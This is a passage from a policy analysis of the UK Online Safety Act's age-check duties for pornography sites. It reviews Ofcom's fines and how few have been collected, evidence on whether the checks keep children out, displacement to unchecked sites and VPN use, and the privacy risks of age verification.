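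| Provider of Fapello | 9 July 2026 | £600,000 + £30,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Blocked UK users |
| Provider of Xgroovy | 4 September 2026 | £700,000 + £30,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Introduced checks |
| ZD Media | 27 November 2026 | £90,000 | 12 and 81 | Payment not yet due |
| Web Prime | 27 November 2026 | £430,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Payment not yet due |
| Provider of Porntrex | 27 November 2026 | £285,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Payment not yet due |
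| Cyberitic | 27 November 2026 | £70,000 | 12 and 102(8) | Payment not yet due |

The details of the November fines come from entries in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, including those on Web Prime, Porntrex and Cyberitic. The four amounts add up to the total Ferguson (2026) reported in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*. For Web Prime, Porntrex and Cyberitic, the table gives the sections Ofcom had been investigating.

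Ofcom has fined the 12 providers, including AVS, First Time Videos and Itai Tech, a total of £6.25 million, not counting daily penalties. It imposed Itai Tech's age-check fine under section 81, so two of the 12 cases rest on Part 5 without section 12. Those two account for only £135,000 of the total. Ofcom has fined only ZD Media under both duties. When it opened that investigation, Ofcom said it would consider section 81 "in addition, or in the alternative" to section 12, which suggests it did not yet know who was responsible for the videos on the company's ten sites.

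The fines vary a great deal. Antoniou (2026) compares the two February fines in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, noting that Kick Online had a single main site and introduced checks before the final decision, while 8579 LLC had several sites and was still in breach. Even the largest fine is less than a tenth of the £18 million that the Act allows.

### Whether foreign companies can ignore the fines

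Most of these companies are based abroad, and few have paid. In *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, a report for the radio station LBC, Hoddinott and Storey found that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 of more than £3 million in fines. In June 2026 Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for the amount it had collected (Ofcom, *Total fines collected under the Online Safety Act*, 2026).

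Ofcom gave Parliament figures four months later for the Act as a whole, including cases unrelated to pornography. According to Griffiths, it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Itai Tech and First Time Videos together owed exactly £135,000, and Ofcom has confirmed that both paid. Every other provider in the table that Ofcom had fined by that date still owed its fine, although Xgroovy's may only just have fallen due.

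The two companies that paid are the two that Ofcom fined under Part 5 alone. Two cases are too few to show that Part 5 providers are more willing to pay, and it is at least as likely that the companies paid because their fines were small.

A provider has at least 28 days to pay a fine. If it has assets in the UK, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs. If it has no UK assets, Ofcom may need foreign police forces or private specialists to find its owners and their assets, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require little information about who runs them. Ofcom has fined the provider of Fapello £630,000 without being able to identify it, as Howse (2026) reports in *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine*.

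A site's provider can also change during a case. On 11 February 2026, nine days before its final decision against 8579 LLC, Ofcom noticed that four of the company's sites now listed Reply Buzzer Ltd as their provider. Ofcom had to open a new investigation into Reply Buzzer, which then failed to answer an information notice sent to it.

The objection is weaker for the age checks themselves. Of the eight pornography providers that Ofcom had fined by September 2026, all except 8579 LLC had either introduced checks or blocked UK users on the sites concerned. In some cases the fine cannot have been the cause, since Youngtek, for example, had checks on all its sites 12 days after Ofcom opened its investigation and eight months before the fine. Kick Online acted after the provisional decision, and AVS completed its checks only after the final decision, when it faced a daily penalty. The prospect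 of enforcement seems to have changed these companies' behaviour more than the fines themselves did, though some might have complied anyway. According to Ofcom's July figures, 27% of the services it had investigated, or about 24 sites, had neither introduced checks nor blocked UK users.

The limits on court orders may help to explain why companies introduce age checks but then do not pay their fines. A court can make an order only if a breach is continuing, and an unpaid fine does not count as one. A company that introduces proper checks therefore keeps its British customers and removes the threat of a block, even if it never pays the fine.

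Griffiths asked the committee to consider letting Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone. He also suggested an easier test for interim orders, clearer rules for extending an order to copies of a blocked site, and a new power for Ofcom to require urgent action without going to court first. An order for non-payment would put pressure on companies such as AVS and Youngtek, whose sites have age checks and can still earn money from British adults. It would matter much less to Fapello, which has already blocked UK users. Ofcom thinks larger companies are more likely to pay, because more of them have assets in the UK, but most of its early cases have involved smaller ones.

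## Whether the checks keep children out, and what they cost in privacy

Ofcom's July 2026 report to Parliament contains the fullest evidence on whether the checks work. Ofcom concluded that they work on sites that use them properly, but not yet across the sector, because users can move to sites without them. It assessed Part 3 and Part 5 sites together, and its main figures do not separate a studio's own videos from users' uploads, so they cannot show how well section 81 works by itself. Ofcom was also judging rules that it enforces, mostly on evidence from their first six months.

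### How many sites have checks

In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Ten more blocked UK visitors, and the other 26 showed pornography to anyone. The ten most popular sites all had checks.

Small sites are far less likely to have age checks. When Ofcom grouped about 200 popular sites by how much traffic they had before July 2025, it found checks on around 90% of the busier sites but on no more than 25% of the quieter ones. Even the quieter sites in that group are among the better known. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) estimated that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography sites.

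The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without checks have become more popular. Losing visitors, and the advertising income they bring, seems to deter providers from using checks more than the price does, especially providers of free sites. The typical provider that Ofcom questioned paid about 6p per check, and none paid more than 30p.

An independent count gives a lower figure. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, visited 154 popular adult sites through a UK connection and found checks on 69 of them (45%). They chose the sites from the most visited in four countries, so some probably have few British users, which may explain part of the gap. The UK figure was still well above those for the other three countries: 38 of the same sites had checks for visitors from France, seven for visitors from Germany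 and four for visitors from Italy.

### What the device-tracking study found

Surveys about pornography depend on children answering honestly, so Ofcom also commissioned a study that recorded which sites and apps children opened. Between October 2025 and March 2026, software tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each on their phones, tablets and computers. Of these children, 54 (8%) visited a pornography site. Half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. The other half, about 4% of all the children in the study, visited at least one site without a check, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw pornography there.

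Ofcom counted a visit whenever a site was open for at least one second, so a visit could mean that a child saw only an age-check page, a notice that the site was unavailable in the UK, or a pop-up advertisement. The software did not record what was on the screen, so Ofcom inferred this from how long children stayed and where they went next. About 65% of visits lasted less than 10 seconds and 87% less than 30. Many children moved quickly from site to site, which suggests that they were looking for one they could get into.

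The short visits don't by themselves show that the checks turned children away. On the two most visited sites with no check, 58% and 75% of visits also lasted less than 10 seconds, so children may leave quickly for other reasons. Long visits are also hard to interpret. Children spent about twice as long in total on sites with an image gate as on those with a front gate, but they may only have been browsing the pictures shown before the check.

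Ofcom left one child out of most of its averages. This child accounted for more than half of the panel's total time on pornography sites, and on 23 of the 28 days visited seven sites of drawn pornography, none of which had an age check. Including this child raises the average time that children who visited pornography sites spent on them from 26 to 68 minutes a month. It was reasonable to keep one person from distorting the averages, but this child is also the study's clearest case of a child the rules did not protect.

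The study probably misses some visits to pornography sites. The children knew about the tracking software, which did not cover games consoles, Chromebooks or Amazon Fire tablets and stopped tracking iPhones and iPads when a VPN was turned on. The study also left out 15- to 17-year-olds, who may well visit more often, since the share of children who visited rose from 5% at ages 8 and 9 to 13% at ages 13 and 14.

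Ofcom had run an earlier phase of the study, with 692 children, before Pornhub introduced checks. It then changed how it recruited and screened the panel, and says the results of the two phases are not comparable. It could compare only the five children who visited pornography sites in both phases. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, which Ofcom treats as a sign that Pornhub's check was effective.

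Five children are too few to support a general conclusion, and there was no similar group without checks to compare them with. Ofcom also selected only children who visited a site in the second phase, which would have excluded any child who gave up pornography because of the checks. Four of the five visited more sites in the second phase than in the first. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first phase, for 26 minutes. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one site with no check.

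### Where the visitors went

Ofcom used estimates from Similarweb, a web-traffic company, to follow about 21,000 adult sites from April 2025 to January 2026. After checks became widespread, total daily visitors fell by roughly a third. Similarweb counts a person twice if they visit two sites, and it misses people who connect to a VPN before they open a site, so the fall does not show that a third of users stopped watching pornography. But some adults do seem to have cut down. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less.

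The age-check industry disputes the largest estimates of the fall in porn use. In *No, UK porn use was not halved by age verification*, the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, put the fall at around 4% across the top 90 sites and 15% for the best-known one. It got these figures by asking AI models to analyse limited public data, so they deserve less weight than Ofcom's. The association fairly points out that some of the lost visitors are children, whom the policy is meant to keep out.

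To see whether users had moved to unchecked sites, Ofcom looked more closely at 58 sites. Traffic fell sharply on those that introduced checks in July 2025 and stayed broadly stable on the 17 that never did. Ten of the 17 grew, by between 8% and 365%, although the largest percentage increases were on sites that started with very few visitors. These figures don't show how many users moved, because 17 sites are a tiny part of the market.

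Search engines make unchecked sites easy to find. Of the children in the tracking study who visited pornography sites, 62% had come directly from a search engine at least once. Ofcom then ran its own searches for general pornographic terms as a logged-out user:

| | Google, May 2026 | Bing, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-page results that led to sites with neither a check nor a UK block | 33% | 54% |
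| Searches that returned at least one such site | 90% | 98% |

Ofcom used different methods for the two search engines, so the figures do not show that Google is safer than Bing. They may also overstate what a child sees when logged in, because both companies apply stricter settings to users they believe to be children. Search engines must minimise children's exposure to pornography, but the Act does not require them to check ages. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on making sites without age checks harder to find.

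### Evidence from the United States

American researchers can measure displacement more precisely because 25 states introduced age-check laws at different times. Pornhub responded to most of these laws by blocking access from the whole state. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 internet users. It compares time spent on adult sites in each blocked state, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, with the same weeks in states that had no block. Trends in the two groups were similar before the block, so the later difference is probably due to the restrictions.

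For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, the researchers estimated the following:

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Remained on sites that had never restricted access | 50 |
| Remained on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

The researchers measured how much time people still spent on restricted sites after the restrictions began. They did not observe VPN use directly, but reasoned that VPNs explained most of that time.

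Other American studies had similar findings. According to Brown and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared traffic to 24 popular adult sites in five states with these laws and ten without. They found that users had moved to sites that ignored the laws and that total visits had fallen. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* reported that internet searches for a major site without checks rose by 48.1% over three months, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. A search shows interest, but the person may not have gone on to use the site or a VPN.

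These results support Ofcom's concern about displacement, but the numbers may not apply to Britain. Pornhub gave most of the affected Americans no way to prove their age, whereas British adults could at first pass a check, so they had less reason to use a VPN. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the American laws during the study but have age checks in the UK. Brown and colleagues also had no data on children and could not see private browsing. Their indirect evidence on children is contradictory. Time on adult sites fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among people aged 25 to 44, which suggests a smaller effect on teenagers, but it fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without.

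### Children and VPNs

About 1.2 million people in the UK used a VPN app on a typical day before 25 July 2025, and the latest figure in Ofcom's report is 2.2 million. The timing suggests that age checks caused much of the rise, but the data do not show users' ages or their reasons. Adults who did not want to prove their age could account for most of the increase.

In March 2026, Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, ranging from 16% of those aged 11 and 12 to 31% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 5% of all the children said they had used one to reach content meant for older people or features with an age limit. That 5% also covers social media and games, so it does not measure access to pornography. It may also be too low, because children may not want to admit breaking a rule.

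Children can also avoid the checks by going to a site that has none or by using an adult's account, so even an exact figure for VPN use would not show how many children avoid them. In a separate Ofcom survey, 16% of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get around age checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation, found that only 7% of the children who said they had avoided a check had used a VPN.

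The Part 5 guidance deals with VPNs mainly by restricting what appears on a site. Ofcom expects providers not to host, share or permit content that encourages children to get around the checks, so they should also remove user comments that recommend a VPN for this purpose. The guidance's list of key steps does not include detecting or blocking VPN connections.

The rise in VPN use has led to a debate about whether children should have access to VPNs. The main argument for a restriction is that a VPN can defeat the checks on many sites at once, however good each check is. But VPNs also have ordinary uses in privacy and security. When Childnet, another online-safety organisation, asked young VPN users why they used one, the most common answer, from 38%, was to stay safe online and protect their privacy. An age limit would also require VPN companies to check their customers' ages, which would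 affect adults who use a VPN to avoid giving out personal data.

The case for restricting VPNs looks weak on the present evidence about pornography, because 47% of the pornography sites that children visited in the tracking study were open to them without a VPN. It would become stronger if most of those sites introduced age checks and children then turned to VPNs.

The age-check duties apply to sites, so a child who uses a VPN to avoid a check does not breach them. Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, gives ministers a power over specified internet services that may be wide enough to cover VPN services. However, the restrictions the Government announced on 15 June 2026 concern social media for under-16s and features such as livestreaming, and Ofcom's summary of them does not mention VPNs.

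### The privacy objections

An age check for pornography can link a person's identity to their sexual interests, and a leak could seriously harm them. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite earlier breaches at adult services, including one in 2015 at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, which exposed data on about 36 million users. Those users had chosen to open an account, but the law now requires checks even for people who only want to watch a free video.

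Digital-rights groups oppose the requirement itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group, argues in its *Condensed Age Verification Resource Guide* (2026) that such laws do more harm than good and undermine adults' right to free speech. A critic quoted in Coda Story's *The global battle to age gate the internet* calls the British checks "dangerous for privacy and freedom of speech". The Open Rights Group, a British organisation, was among the respondents that warned Ofcom about the cost to smaller services. Some of them feared that cost would also affect the quality of the systems services choose.

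In a joint statement in 2026, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office said that providers must comply with both child safety and privacy rules. A provider may process personal data to check ages if the method is necessary, proportionate to the risk and lawful under data protection rules. Ofcom does not expect a provider to use a method whose risks to people's rights outweigh its benefits.

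One way to reduce the privacy risk is to keep the data away from the pornography site. Eighteen of the 19 pornography services that Ofcom questioned relied entirely on outside companies for their age checks. Several said these companies told them only whether a user had passed or failed, so the site never received a face scan or passport. One service said its supplier kept facial images and identity documents for up to an hour. These are the services' own accounts, and Ofcom did not report auditing them.

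A pass/fail result keeps the user's personal data from the site, but not necessarily from the company that runs the check. The most common systems still require a name, email address, phone number or image of the user's face, although more private designs are becoming available, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026). With one such design, "double anonymity", the site does not learn who the user is and the age-check company does not learn what the user is watching. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that 40 of the 69 sites with UK checks offered at least one option described as double-anonymous, but they add that users generally cannot verify the claim. French rules require sites to offer a double-anonymity option, but Ofcom's guidance does not.

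Some of Ofcom's other advice may lead companies to handle more data. Ofcom wants services to consider repeating checks, since one successful check can otherwise give a child lasting access to an adult's account. It also wants services to let people appeal when a check gets their age wrong, and someone who chose a face scan to avoid showing an identity document may have to show one to appeal.

A 2025 breach at Discord, a chat platform, shows that appealing an age check can put users' identity documents at risk. Discord used an outside company, 5CA, to review appeals about users' ages. The breach may have exposed photographs of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The Age Verification Providers Association, apparently referring to the same incident, told Ofcom that the system was not designed for such sensitive data and that collecting less would have reduced the damage.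 That is a fair defence of specialist age-check companies, but it does not help users much because they cannot easily tell which company will handle their documents if a check goes wrong.

Many users refuse age checks because they worry about their privacy. In February 2026 Ofcom surveyed 5,591 people aged 16 and over who had watched pornography online. Some said they did not plan to watch it again because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 94% gave at least one reason related to personal data: 76% did not want to share their information, 75% feared it would not be protected, and 71% did not trust the companies running the checks. Among people who still watched pornography but had chosen not to prove their age, 96% had concerns about personal data.

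These percentages describe people who had already refused or been put off, so they do not show how common such fears are among all users. But they are some evidence that better privacy could make the checks more effective. An adult who trusts the check has less reason to use a VPN or visit an unchecked site, so sites that introduce checks would lose fewer visitors to sites that ignore the law.
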